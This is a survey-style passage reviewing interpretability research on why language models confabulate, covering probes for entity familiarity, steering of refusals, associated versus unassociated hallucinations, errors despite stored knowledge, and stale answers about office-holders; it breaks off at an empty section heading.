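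Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found that the same small Gemma chat model invented answers about entities that a probe could identify as fake. The probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 from the fifth layer onwards, yet the model made up an answer to roughly 70 percent of questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" The probe may have relied partly on how the names look, but the output of a single attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993.

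Steering along the direction between the average states for real and fake entities made the model decline less often, not more often as hoped. Galeone and colleagues had more success when they took a detection direction built from the model's output vocabulary and turned it 15 degrees towards a direction that promotes refusals. This raised refusals about plausible inventions, such as the "Treaty of Valmora", from 13 to 60 percent, with one mistaken refusal in 55 questions about real things. A small Llama model refused every fake entity without any steering, although its detection and refusal directions were almost as far apart as in the steered model. A model can therefore detect a gap in its knowledge without acting on it, and the angle between the two directions does not predict whether it will do both.

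Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* tested a larger open model, Qwen3.6-27B, and found the familiarity signal there too, with an AUROC of 0.814 for the best single feature. Steering that feature did not improve the model's choice of when to decline. Removing 200 features at once had a large and statistically strong effect compared with removing 200 random ones, but it made the model worse. Wrong answers about known entities rose from 62 to 77 percent, and correct ones fell from 8 percent to zero. Because the model gave so few correct answers to begin with, the test could show little about preserving knowledge.

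### Reading the state or reading the question

A probe that predicts refusals may also be responding to the wording of the question. If a model tends to decline questions that mention 2025, anyone could predict many of its refusals by looking for the year, without examining the model's internals. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) built ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions, partly to separate these possibilities.

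The questions cover science, history, culture and cinema. 143 are about well-known facts from before the training cutoff, and 488 are about events that Kazei classed as later. With only these two groups, nearly all the questions the model couldn't answer would be about recent events, so a probe for wrong answers could succeed just by detecting recent dates. Kazei therefore added 153 questions about obscure facts from before the cutoff. One asks who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer, Rod Steiger, was probably in the training data, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently named someone else. The model correctly answered 62 percent of the well-known questions, 33 percent of the obscure ones and 19 percent of the ones classed as post-cutoff.

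As a further control, Kazei trained four classifiers that had no access to the hidden state. One used the words of the question, and the others used properties such as its length, the year it mentioned, its subject area and its expected difficulty. The probe then gets credit only for what it adds:

margin = accuracy of the probe − accuracy of the best prompt-only classifier

If the probe were 90 percent accurate and a classifier that saw only the question were 85 percent accurate, only the 5-point difference could be evidence that the probe detects anything beyond the question.

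On ConfabQA, the margin for predicting whether the model would decline or give a wrong answer was 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B, and 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B. Llama's margin was within the variation between different splits of the data. Llama declined 97.5 percent of the post-cutoff questions it failed to answer correctly, which left only 12 wrong answers to compare with its refusals on those questions. On two other factual question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, a probe for Llama's refusals had margins of 18 and 25 points. Llama's weak ConfabQA result is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the signal.

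Nobody had systematically checked ConfabQA's reference answers before the experiments. An automated audit of 400 answers in the post-cutoff group flagged 22 as wrong or based on a false premise and another 43 as ambiguous. A bad reference answer can cause a correct reply to be marked wrong, but cannot cause it to be marked as a refusal, so the comparison between refusals and wrong answers is less affected by these errors than a measure of accuracy would be.

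Qwen's refusals also suggest that declining is not the default in every model. All 147 were on questions in the post-cutoff group. Qwen never declined an obscure older question, although it got two thirds of them wrong. Kazei infers that Qwen tries to answer by default and refuses when it detects a sign that the question is about something after its cutoff. Llama, which declines far more often, looks closer to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Kazei considers training a likely reason, because Llama's developers describe a stage that teaches the model to decline questions it had answered confidently and wrongly. Two models can confabulate about the same fact for different reasons, one because a familiar name suppressed its refusal and the other because nothing prompted a refusal.

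### Refusals that turn into answers

Kazei next pushed the hidden state once, at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began its reply. The table gives the results for Qwen, with 30 questions in each row. The push away from refusal was 0.3 times the average length of the hidden state, and the push towards refusal was 0.9 times that length.

| Reply without steering | After a push away from refusal | After a push towards refusal |
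|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | No refusals | 97% begin like a refusal, 30% are full refusals |
| Refusal | 40% still refusals, 53% wrong answers | All still refusals |
| Correct answer | All still correct | 63% begin like a refusal, 57% are still correct |

Most of the steered replies to questions in the first row began with something like "As of", the model's usual opening for a refusal, but then gave an answer. Forcing the model to start with those words, without changing its hidden state, also produced full refusals about a third of the time. Steering therefore seems to work by determining the first word. The probe's direction supports this, since the ten tokens it promotes most are all versions of "as". A signal this close to the output shows that the model is about to begin a refusal, but not what earlier computation led to it.

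In Gemma, pushing the hidden state by no more than its own length turned 30 to 40 percent of wrong answers into full refusals, compared with 3 to 20 percent for pushes of the same size in random directions. A far larger push raised this to 87 percent, but at that strength the size of the push may matter as much as its direction. Llama gave too few wrong answers for a clear test.

### The search for a mark of confabulation

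If confabulation were a distinct internal state, some feature might be active when a model makes something up and inactive when it doesn't. Kazei used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features to look for one in Qwen. The features most associated with wrong answers tracked the topic, the phrasing and the format of the reply, and none behaved like a general marker of confabulation. Kazei did find a feature for refusal, which is active on every refusal and makes the model more likely to open with "as". Amplifying it enough made all 30 wrong answers tested begin like refusals.

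Kazei interprets this as ordinary answering with a fact missing. When asked for an actor, a model may identify the kind of answer required, gather whatever the question calls up, and produce the most likely name, whether or not it has stored the right one. The name is usually correct if the model has stored the fact, but the same steps produce a name even if it hasn't. The difference is that a fact is missing, and the model need not have a feature that represents this.

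The interpretation is plausible, but a failed search can't establish it. Kazei searched only one layer near the end of the network, using a dictionary that was trained on the base version of the model and accounted for only about half of the variation in the hidden states. The search would have missed a signal that was spread thinly over many features, or one that appeared earlier in the network or during the answer. Kazei also counts every wrong answer as a confabulation, so the group may include errors about facts the model had learned but failed to retrieve, as well as some answers that were merely out of date. A feature that marks only one kind of error would be harder to find in the combined group.

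There is some reason to keep looking in other models for a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, because Qwen may be a poor place to find it. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model that predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, after excluding refusals. The feature was also active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information. In Kazei's tests on PopQA, a probe for correct answers had a margin of 24.9 points in Llama and only 4.4 in Qwen, and most of Llama's margin remained after Kazei removed the refusals. A Qwen model larger than the Llama one had a margin of 5.8 points, so size alone does not explain the difference.

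Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) report in *Where Confabulation Lives* that they extracted directions associated with confabulation from prompts about unknown entities and used them to change models' behaviour. These directions could represent the act of inventing, but they could also represent an unfamiliar name or the choice to answer, since both accompany confabulation in such prompts. A test on familiar subjects with missing facts, like the Karpathy question, would help distinguish these possibilities.

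### Whether to answer and what to answer

Turning the refusal switch can produce a made-up answer or prevent one, but the switch alone doesn't explain confabulation, because a model also has to get past the tendency to decline before it can give a correct answer. Suppressing the "can't answer" features led the model to answer the Jordan question correctly, with "Basketball", and the Batkin question with a random sport. The switch was in the same position both times, so whether the answer was true or invented depended on what else the model had available.

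Kazei's results support the same conclusion. A stronger push away from refusal, 1.2 times the length of the hidden state, turned 77 percent of Qwen's refusals into wrong answers and very few into correct ones. If Qwen had stored the facts needed to answer those questions, many more of the new answers should have been correct. The same push left 93 percent of Qwen's correct answers intact. Pushing towards refusal stopped wrong answers but also spoiled some correct ones, so the switch affects more than confabulations.

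When a model makes up an answer, the content has to come from something other than knowledge of the answer. The question about Batkin called for a sport, and the model's sports features supplied the category, with little or nothing learned about him to narrow it down. Cheang and colleagues call errors of this sort unassociated hallucinations. The answer about Karpathy was also a guess, but it depended much more on what the model had learned about the subject, since Karpathy works on deep learning and the paper is among the best known in that field.

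Steering a model to the right answer is harder than changing whether it answers. When Kazei steered along a direction for correctness, only a few answers changed, mostly the same borderline cases, and steering either way had similar effects. This fits Simhi and colleagues' finding that steering had a weak effect when the model lacked the fact. Steering can make a refusal more likely because the model can always produce the words of a refusal, but it cannot supply an actor's name that the model never learned.

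## Wrong answers about things the model knows

A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". The same model may complete the sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago". Cheang and colleagues use examples like these to argue that the two errors arise differently, though a user would probably say that the model made something up both times. "Portland" is an unassociated hallucination, a wrong answer that depends little on anything the model learned about the subject. "Chicago" is an associated hallucination, a wrong answer that comes from a strong learned link to the subject. Obama lived and taught law in Chicago, but he wasn't born there.

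If they are right, the Obama error follows the ordinary steps of recall (subject enrichment, transfer and extraction), while the Johnston error mostly bypasses them.

### Measuring how much an answer depends on the subject

Cheang and colleagues used 12,293 prompts, drawn from Wikidata, about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They did not test birthplaces, so Obama's birthplace is only an illustration. They ran the prompts through two open base models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, and always took the most probable continuation.

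For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the subject's tokens, so that the rest of the prompt could no longer draw on the person's name. Then they measured how far the model's predictions shifted, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½ (P + Q)

P is the model's probabilities for the next token in the normal run, Q is its probabilities with attention blocked, and M is the average of the two. KL(P‖M) adds up P × log(P/M) over all tokens and grows as P moves away from M. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with nothing in common. If a model gives one name 90 percent and another 10 percent, the divergence is 0.53 when blocking reverses these figures and about 0.01 when it only changes them to 80 and 20 percent.

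A wrong answer counted as associated if its divergence exceeded the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Mistral's results were similar.

The threshold is a somewhat arbitrary point on a continuous scale. Some correct answers must fall below the average for correct answers, so they would count as unassociated too. An error just below the threshold may depend on the subject nearly as much as one just above it.

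### Whether the labels guarantee the result

Cheang and colleagues sorted errors by the effect of blocking attention from the subject, so, as they acknowledge, this attention is bound to matter more for associated hallucinations than for unassociated ones. They therefore also corrupted the hidden states at the subject's tokens and at the last token of the prompt. Both changes had large effects on correct answers and associated hallucinations, and much weaker effects on unassociated ones.

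This validation is only partly independent, although they present it as independent. Information about the subject reaches the last token through attention, so corrupting that information at its source should have much the same effect as blocking the attention that carries it.

Measurements taken before the blocked connection are more persuasive. At the subject's tokens, hidden states for associated hallucinations were about as large as those for correct answers, while those for unassociated hallucinations were about 5 percent smaller in the middle layers. The difference was small but appeared in nearly every layer.

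The difference is much larger when people are grouped by fame, which Cheang and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia page views. For the least-viewed people, 5 percent of Llama's answers were correct, 1 percent were associated hallucinations and 94 percent were unassociated ones. For the most-viewed people, the figures were 52, 14 and 34 percent. Associated hallucinations therefore made up about three in ten errors about well-known people and about one in a hundred errors about obscure people.

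In the early layers, the states at the last token were very similar across prompts, with an average cosine of about 0.9. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 among unassociated ones. This is probably because information about a particular person pushes the states apart, and without it they mostly reflect the prompts' shared wording.

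That cluster of unassociated hallucinations is partly a result of the labelling, because Cheang and colleagues selected them for receiving little information from the subject. But the labelling does not force associated hallucinations to lie among the correct answers. On a separation score from −1 to 1, where values near zero mean that two groups overlap, associated hallucinations scored 0.002 against correct answers, while unassociated hallucinations scored 0.40.

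### What the detectors detect

As expected from this overlap, associated hallucinations were hard to detect. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers in Llama-3-8B.

| Signal | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden states | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
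| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Each probe was trained on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested on 200 of each. The page-view count in the last row requires no access to the model, yet it found unassociated hallucinations almost as well as reading hidden states did. A detector that scores well on them may therefore mostly be detecting that a person is obscure. The known-entity features in Gemma and Claude would give a detector that information.

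The best score for associated hallucinations, 0.69 (95 percent confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), is still clearly better than guessing. The hidden states therefore contain some information that separates "Chicago" errors from correct answers, although it may be about something that only correlates with correctness. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned. The results support that conclusion, but not the stronger claim that the states contain nothing about truth.

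The mix of errors in a test can also change how good a detector looks. When Cheang and colleagues trained probes on both kinds of error together, the AUROC for unassociated hallucinations fell from about 0.9 to 0.8. The same detector will look better on a benchmark full of obscure people than on one about celebrities, whom users may ask about more often.

### Training a model to decline

Cheang and colleagues next tried to train Llama to decline questions it would get wrong. They trained one copy on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations, with the wrong answers replaced by refusals, and 1,000 unchanged correct answers. They trained a second copy the same way, using associated hallucinations. The table shows how often each copy declined new questions of each kind.

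| Questions on which the original model gave | Trained on unassociated hallucinations | Trained on associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| An unassociated hallucination | 82% | 23.5% |
| An associated hallucination | 28% | 33% |

The first copy also declined 29.5 percent of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. It treated associated hallucinations almost exactly as it treated correct answers, which would be expected if the training had taught it to decline when little information arrived from the subject.

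The second copy did poorly on the errors it had trained on. Cheang and colleagues say this is because each associated hallucination carries information about a different person, so the examples share no pattern that a model could learn. But a single pass through 2,000 examples is light training, and a model trained for longer might learn a pattern that this one missed.

The double dissociation is asymmetric. Training on unassociated hallucinations changed them and left associated ones mostly unchanged, but training on associated hallucinations changed both kinds a little. The result is stronger evidence that unassociated hallucinations have something in common with each other than that associated hallucinations have their own mechanism.

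### Knowing the person and knowing the answer

A model can learn a lot about a celebrity without learning the name of the celebrity's mother. Cheang and colleagues measured whether the wrong answer came from learned links but did not test whether the model could also have produced the right one, so an associated hallucination may involve a fact the model has learned or one it hasn't. Stale answers, which repeat a link that used to be correct, probably include both cases.

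Simhi and colleagues tested directly whether models knew the right answer. They gave three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with three solved examples in each prompt. Each model answered every question six times, once with the most probable tokens and five times with some randomness. A model counted as knowing the fact if all six answers matched the reference exactly, and as lacking it if none did.

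Llama-3.1-8B answered 66 percent of the TriviaQA questions correctly in all six attempts and 31 percent incorrectly in all six. On Natural Questions, which is harder, the figures were 31 and 64 percent. Simhi and colleagues set aside the few questions with mixed results.

To make the models err on questions they could answer, the researchers asked those questions again with different introductions. Some told the model to be accurate, some imitated a particular kind of person, and some were ordinary requests for help. One was a story, with deliberate typing errors, about two students who only need to pass a test. The models then got 4 to 6 percent of the known TriviaQA questions wrong, and 7 to 14 percent of those from Natural Questions.

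In one case, Llama had consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". The instruction may not be the only cause, because the new prompts also contained fewer solved examples than the knowledge test, one instead of three.

Different models made these errors on mostly different questions. Among questions that two models both knew, the sets they got wrong overlapped by only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 means identical sets, so the errors can't come simply from a few badly worded questions. Within one model, a probe trained to detect errors under one type of introduction worked nearly as well under the others, which suggests that different introductions disrupt recall in a similar way.

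Two differences may explain why these probes succeeded while detection of associated hallucinations was weak. First, Simhi and colleagues read the hidden state at the end of the answer, whereas Cheang and colleagues read it just before the answer began. Signs of a mismatch may appear only after the model has produced "Arctic fox" and can process those words together with the question. Second, the two groups of errors differ, since many associated hallucinations may concern facts the model never learned.

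### What steering recovers

Simhi and colleagues' steering test applied a separate adjustment for each kind of error to 48 attention heads. It corrected up to 22 percent of errors despite knowledge but under 8 percent of the others. The gap varied a good deal. In Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA, with ordinary requests for help, steering corrected 21 percent of errors despite knowledge and 5 percent of the others. In the same model on Natural Questions, with the story about the two students, the figures were 7 and 5 percent. Steering spoiled no more than 7 percent of the correct answers. In a preliminary run on Llama, steering MLP layers instead of attention heads corrected 32 percent of errors despite knowledge but spoiled about 15 percent of correct answers.

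The gap shows that the knowledge test measured something real, but a single mechanism could still cause both kinds of error. A model that has just given the right answer six times probably still ranks it near the top when a new introduction causes an error, so a little steering can move it back to first place. If the right answer was never near the top, the same steering will usually fail, even if both errors arose in the same way. Steering also failed to correct most of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer. Either the method is weak or having the fact somewhere in the weights is often not enough to produce the right answer.

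### Confident errors

Simhi and colleagues also sorted errors by the model's certainty. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and how much the meaning of the answer varied across repeated samples. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated correct answers from errors. Depending on the model, dataset and measure, 9 to 43 percent of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer fell on the certain side of the cut-off.

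Chance could explain some of this, because any cut-off will put a few errors on the wrong side. An earlier paper, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), tested this by checking whether the same questions produced confident errors under two different introductions. For Llama on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by probability, the overlap was 27 percent. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by less than 4 percent, so confident errors are a fairly stable group.

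Chat training seems to make models more confident in their errors. About a fifth of the errors from the base version of Mistral had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of those from the chat version had a probability of at least 0.9. Larger size did not reduce this confidence in the one comparison available, where Gemma-2-27B was as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so.

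Methods that withhold an answer when the model seems uncertain did well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones. This is expected, because methods that rely on uncertainty will miss errors selected for lacking it. Prompting the model to reflect on its answer worked worst. Probes on hidden states lost little accuracy, and training them on extra confident errors improved their results by 1 to 5 percent over the existing methods. Hidden states may therefore contain evidence of an error that the output probabilities lack.

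### Asking again in other words

Kim and colleagues also test whether the model can produce the right answer, but they search for it much more widely. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each question and combined them with several instructions and five settings for output randomness. If the model gives even one right answer under any combination, they classify the original error as a semantic illusion rather than a confabulation.

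When prompts asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B only for an answer, 62 percent of the wrong answers were semantic illusions. Once the models had permission to say "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36 to 4 percent and expressed uncertainty rose from 2 to 32 percent.

Most of that drop comes from relabelling. A question leaves the confabulation group if the model says "I don't know" just once under any of the conditions, even though it still gives its confident wrong answer to the original prompt. The result does show that the models could hedge on most of these questions when prompted to, so a persistent wrong answer is poor evidence that a model has no internal sign of its ignorance.

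Kim and colleagues then tested existing methods for detecting and correcting errors. Seven methods based on uncertainty corrected, on average, 29.5 percent of the semantic illusions they detected and 3.9 percent of the confabulations they detected. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20 percent of confabulations, so confabulations were at least partly due to missing knowledge.

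The few confabulations that remained after the model was allowed to say "I don't know" were also harder to detect. Uncertainty-based methods missed half of them, compared with about a third before the model had that option. Simhi and colleagues found a similar weakness for facts that a model did know. These methods can miss an error made with high certainty whether or not the model knows the right answer, which is a good reason to treat certainty and knowledge as separate properties.

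One objection to the gap in correction rates is that a category defined by the model never giving the right answer will naturally resist correction. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were given only the original question, and that the gap also appeared for methods that use no paraphrases. This rules out any leak from the labels into the methods, but a low probability of the right answer would still cause both the label and the failed correction. The same explanation could apply to the steering results.

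A wide search can also find right answers by luck. Thirty paraphrases, three instructions and five settings make 450 replies. If a model that is guessing has a 1 percent chance of being right each time, and the guesses are independent, the chance of at least one correct reply is

1 − 0.99^450 ≈ 0.99

Real guesses are far from independent, so the true figure would be lower. But a question such as which ocean contains the Java Trench has only a handful of plausible answers, and a model could easily guess the right one. Luck is a less likely explanation for the typical semantic illusion, which Gemma answered correctly on about one paraphrase in six and Llama on about one in eight.

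### One answer under three schemes

Suppose a model gives Obama's birthplace as Chicago instead of Honolulu. Suppose also that Kim and colleagues' wider set of prompts includes the six runs that Simhi and colleagues use to test knowledge. The label for this error then depends on the model's other answers.

| Answers under other prompts | Simhi and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "Honolulu" in all six runs | Error despite knowledge | Semantic illusion |
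| "Honolulu" in three of the six runs | Set aside | Semantic illusion |
| "Chicago" in all six runs, "Honolulu" under one other paraphrase | Missing knowledge | Semantic illusion |
| "Chicago" every time except for one "I don't know" | Missing knowledge | Expressed uncertainty |
| "Chicago" every time | Missing knowledge | Confabulation |

The two schemes differ most clearly in the third row. Kim and colleagues treat the knowledge as accessible if the model gives even one correct reply, but Simhi and colleagues never see that reply, so they treat the fact as absent.

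Cheang and colleagues would block attention from "Barack Obama" in the original prompt and measure how much the prediction changed, ignoring these other answers. If the prediction changed a lot, they would classify "Chicago" as an associated hallucination in every row, including the last, where the model shows no sign of knowing the right answer under the other two schemes.

These labels are compatible because the tests behind them measure different things. Blocking attention shows where the wrong answer came from, and repeating the question shows whether the model could have given the right one. A model might rely on a strong link to Chicago because it never learned about Honolulu, or because that link outweighs a weaker one to Honolulu. Telling these cases apart requires running both tests on the same errors.

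### Whether knowledge belongs to the model or the test

Whether a model counts as knowing an answer depends on which prompts are used and how often the right answer has to appear. Simhi and colleagues tested how much their labels depended on such choices by varying the examples in the prompt, the randomness, and the number and length of the answers. On average, any two versions of the test agreed on 92 to 94 percent of questions. Agreement fell to about 80 percent when they removed the solved examples from the prompt, even though the model was the same.

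They also accept that a model may encode a fact but never produce it, and that their test would then record the fact as missing. Kim and colleagues are more explicit and call their labels "diagnostics, not intrinsic model properties".

Researchers can rely less on repeated questioning by examining the model's probabilities as it begins its answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) did this for Qwen and Llama models of 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, adding up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer. In the chat versions, the right answer already had substantial probability in 16 to 47 percent of the cases where the model answered wrongly, and this share rose with model size.

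Wrong answers differed from correct ones in how the model spread that probability. Suppose it gives 20 percent to "America", 18 percent to "United States", 15 percent to "USA" and 30 percent to "Canada". The right country has 53 percent in total, but the model answers "Canada" because that is the most probable single wording. This kind of error can happen without a missing fact or a misleading link. It is also hard to treat knowledge as yes-or-no, since the right answer can have any share of the probability.

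The distinction between missing knowledge and failed recall matters more as models improve. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and concluded that the strongest had encoded more than 95 percent of them. If so, most of their remaining errors on such facts are failures of recall, and the paper found that letting a model reason before answering can help. Developers commonly train models on Wikipedia, which makes its facts more likely to be encoded. Facts that appear in only a few obscure documents may still be missing altogether.

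A model may be able to recall a fact but fail to use it when answering a larger question. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two candidates. It also asked separately for the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate and the fact that fitted the right one. One version of Claude, labelled Claude-low, answered both of these questions correctly in 76 percent of cases, but chose the wrong candidate in 19 percent of those cases. These errors made up 61 percent of all its wrong choices, while cases in which it knew neither fact made up at most 5.5 percent. Testing the model on one fact at a time would therefore suggest that it had the knowledge it needed in most of the cases it got wrong.

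## Stale answers

Elbadry and colleagues could tell stale answers from invented ones with a probe in six open chat models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. However, the models' MLP layers contributed to both kinds of answer in nearly the same pattern. Knowing what the probe detects, and whether the models use that information, would help reconcile these results.

### Five categories from dated histories

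Wikidata records who has held each of many posts and when. Elbadry and colleagues used these records to write 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts. Each question asks for a head of government, a head coach, the chair of an organisation or the owner of a company in a given year between 2010 and 2026. They kept only years with a single holder throughout, so every question has one right answer.

A fact counts as drifted for a model if the holder at the model's training cutoff differs from the holder in April 2026, whether or not the model learned either name. The same fact can be drifted for Llama-2, whose cutoff was September 2022, but not for Gemma 2, whose cutoff was June 2024. The table shows the range of counts across the six models for each of the five answer categories.

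| Category | Has the fact drifted? | Whom the model names | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | 261–763 |
| Anachronism | No | Someone who left before the cutoff | 130–545 |
| Stale recall | Yes | Someone who left before the cutoff | 18–190 |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | 19–165 |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody in the recorded history | 135–864 |

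Most people would take "stale answer" to mean the obsolete-current category. For example, when asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, Llama-2 named Tom Wolf, who was governor at the model's cutoff but left office in January 2023. The comparison with confabulations excludes such answers and covers only stale recalls, such as "Tuchel" for PSG's coach.

The models recalled few of these facts. Depending on the model, 54 to 78 percent of answers fall outside the table, mostly because they concerned an unchanged fact and did not name anyone in its history. Even among wrong answers about drifted facts, 52 to 86 percent were confabulations and 7 to 27 percent were stale recalls.

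### A probe for changed facts

The drift probe is a linear classifier that takes the hidden state at the first meaningful token of the model's answer and predicts whether the fact has drifted. Elbadry and colleagues kept all questions about the same fact on one side of the split between training and test data, so the probe could not succeed by memorising, for example, that PSG's coach had changed. They also restricted the questions to years after the cutoff, to make it harder for the probe to succeed by detecting recent dates. This restriction lowered the AUROC from 0.94–0.98 to 0.80–0.93.

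Some of the shortcut may remain. According to the paper's appendix, the label depends on whether the person holding the position in the year asked about took over after the cutoff, so a question about 2026 is more likely to be labeled as drifted than one about 2023.

In every model, the probe's average score was positive for stale recalls and negative for anachronisms, even though both name people who left before the cutoff. The probe therefore detects more than the name of a former holder. The signal also carried over to new kinds of fact. In a larger set with 18 relations, probes trained on 17 averaged an AUROC of 0.82 on the one left out.

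Methods that look for errors or uncertainty averaged only 0.49 to 0.56 on the same task. Elbadry and colleagues attribute most of this gap to confident stale recalls. But the models were also wrong about most unchanged facts, so even a perfect error detector would flag those errors as well as the errors about drifted facts. A low score at detecting drift is therefore weak evidence that a method misses stale answers. A more direct test used entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. An entropy threshold missed 55 percent of stale recalls.

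### Drift, correctness and uncertainty

Elbadry and colleagues also trained probes for correctness and uncertainty and compared their weights with those of the drift probe. The absolute cosine similarities were at most 0.09, with a median of 0.025. Random directions in such large spaces are also nearly perpendicular, so the correlations between the probes' scores are more informative. Drift scores correlated with correctness scores at −0.12 to −0.02 and with uncertainty scores at no more than 0.20 in absolute value. The drift probe is therefore unlikely to be just detecting uncertainty.

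They then removed the correctness and uncertainty directions from the hidden states and retrained the drift probe, whose AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. The test is not very sensitive, though. Correctness and uncertainty scores are clearly related, with correlations of up to −0.40, yet for each of the three probes, removing the other two directions changed the AUROC by no more than 0.008. A retrained probe can usually recover the same information from other directions in a hidden state with thousands of entries.

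Directions computed from group averages gave a different result. The difference between the average states for drifted and unchanged facts had absolute cosine similarities of 0.09 to 0.60 with the corresponding differences for correctness and uncertainty. Elbadry and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the groups, since most questions about drifted facts get wrong answers. A trained probe can thus separate drift from the other two properties, though the three tend to occur together.

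### Telling a stale name from an invented one

Another probe, trained only on stale recalls and confabulations, distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 across the models, averaging 0.96. The lowest figure, for Qwen-2.5, is also the least certain, because that model produced only 18 stale recalls and a 20 percent test set would contain about four of them.

This is good evidence that hidden states differ between the two kinds of answer, but the difference may have little to do with time. The probe reads the state after the model has begun its answer. In a stale recall, that answer is a name with a real link to the subject, as in an associated hallucination, whereas a confabulated answer usually has no such link. A probe that detected these links would separate the two groups without detecting whether an answer was out of date.

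The subject's fame could also help. A model is more likely to have learned a former coach of PSG than one of a small club, so stale recalls probably concern better-known subjects. Cheang and colleagues' baseline of Wikipedia page views would be a useful check, because Elbadry and colleagues tested other explanations only for the drift probe.

### The same course through the layers

To see how the models produced the two kinds of answer, Elbadry and colleagues used direct logit attribution, which splits the score of an answer token into the parts that each layer added:

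score = u · h(0) + Σ u · a(l) + Σ u · m(l)

Here u is the list of weights that converts the final state into a score for that token, h(0) is the starting state, and a(l) and m(l) are what attention and the MLP add at layer l. The formula leaves out a rescaling step before the output. They plotted the MLP contributions, u · m(l), layer by layer for stale recalls and for confabulations. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.82 to 0.997 and averaged 0.94. In each model, the two curves peaked at the same layer.

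So the MLP layers seem to promote an outdated name and an invented one in much the same way. This is consistent with a shared final stage but does not establish a shared mechanism. Correlation ignores size, so contributions of 1, 2 and 4 correlate perfectly with contributions of 2, 4 and 8. Late layers often do the most to promote whatever token the model produces, so curves for correct answers might look similar too. The comparison also leaves out attention, where Cheang and colleagues found the clearest difference between errors that depend on the subject and errors that don't.

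The difference is partly visible in the output. Stale recalls had lower entropy than confabulations, and their entropy overlapped more with that of correct answers. But the model was not quite as confident in stale recalls as in correct answers. Only 31 percent of stale recalls had lower entropy than the median correct answer, compared with the 50 percent expected if the two distributions were the same.

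### Competition between office-holders

Elbadry and colleagues next computed a steering direction from the difference between the average hidden states for stale recalls and stable-correct answers about heads of government. Removing this direction from the hidden states changed none of 300 answers in Llama-2 and 4 to 9 percent of answers in three other models. Stale recalls were no easier to change than other answers, and most of the changes affected confabulations.

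Adding the direction had a much larger effect. When it was scaled to the length of the average hidden state, adding it lowered the outdated holder's score by 1.7 to 6.5 points, depending on the model, and raised the current holder's score by 0.03 to 4.0. Probability also moved between candidates when the original answer was correct or invented. Elbadry and colleagues therefore interpret the direction as a measure of competition between holders (how active other candidates were during recall) rather than staleness.

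The current holder of a post can be a candidate answer even if they were appointed after the model's training cutoff. Luis Enrique had coached Barcelona and Spain before he joined PSG, so a model could link him to coaching a top team even if its training data didn't mention his new job. The proposed explanation is that the model compares such candidates during recall and stores the result in its hidden state, but doesn't use that result to produce the answer.

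### How information can be readable but unused

A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, x and y, and the lead of the model's chosen name over its closest rival depends only on x. Transformers also rescale a hidden state before reading it, so divide by the state's length:

lead = 2x / √(x² + y²)

| Case | (x, y) | Probe score (y) | Lead of the chosen name |
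|---|---|---|---|
| Stale answer | (3, 1) | 1 | 1.90 |
| Invented answer | (3, −1) | −1 | 1.90 |
| Either answer with y removed | (3, 0) | 0 | 2.00 |
| Stale answer with 9 added to y | (3, 10) | 10 | 0.57 |

A probe that reads y separates the two answers perfectly, although y has the same effect on both outputs. Removing y hardly changes the lead, but a very large push along y reduces the lead because the rescaling shrinks x. A direction can therefore have almost no effect when removed and a strong effect when amplified, even if the model doesn't use what the direction represents. Elbadry and colleagues acknowledge that strong interventions can act through pathways the model doesn't normally use.

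We still don't know whether the models use the drift information, because these experiments tested a different direction. The mean absolute cosine between the steering direction and the drift probe was 0.06. Showing that the models ignore drift would require removing the information the probe detects, ideally along several directions at once so that the models could not use a copy stored elsewhere.

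### How often the fact changes

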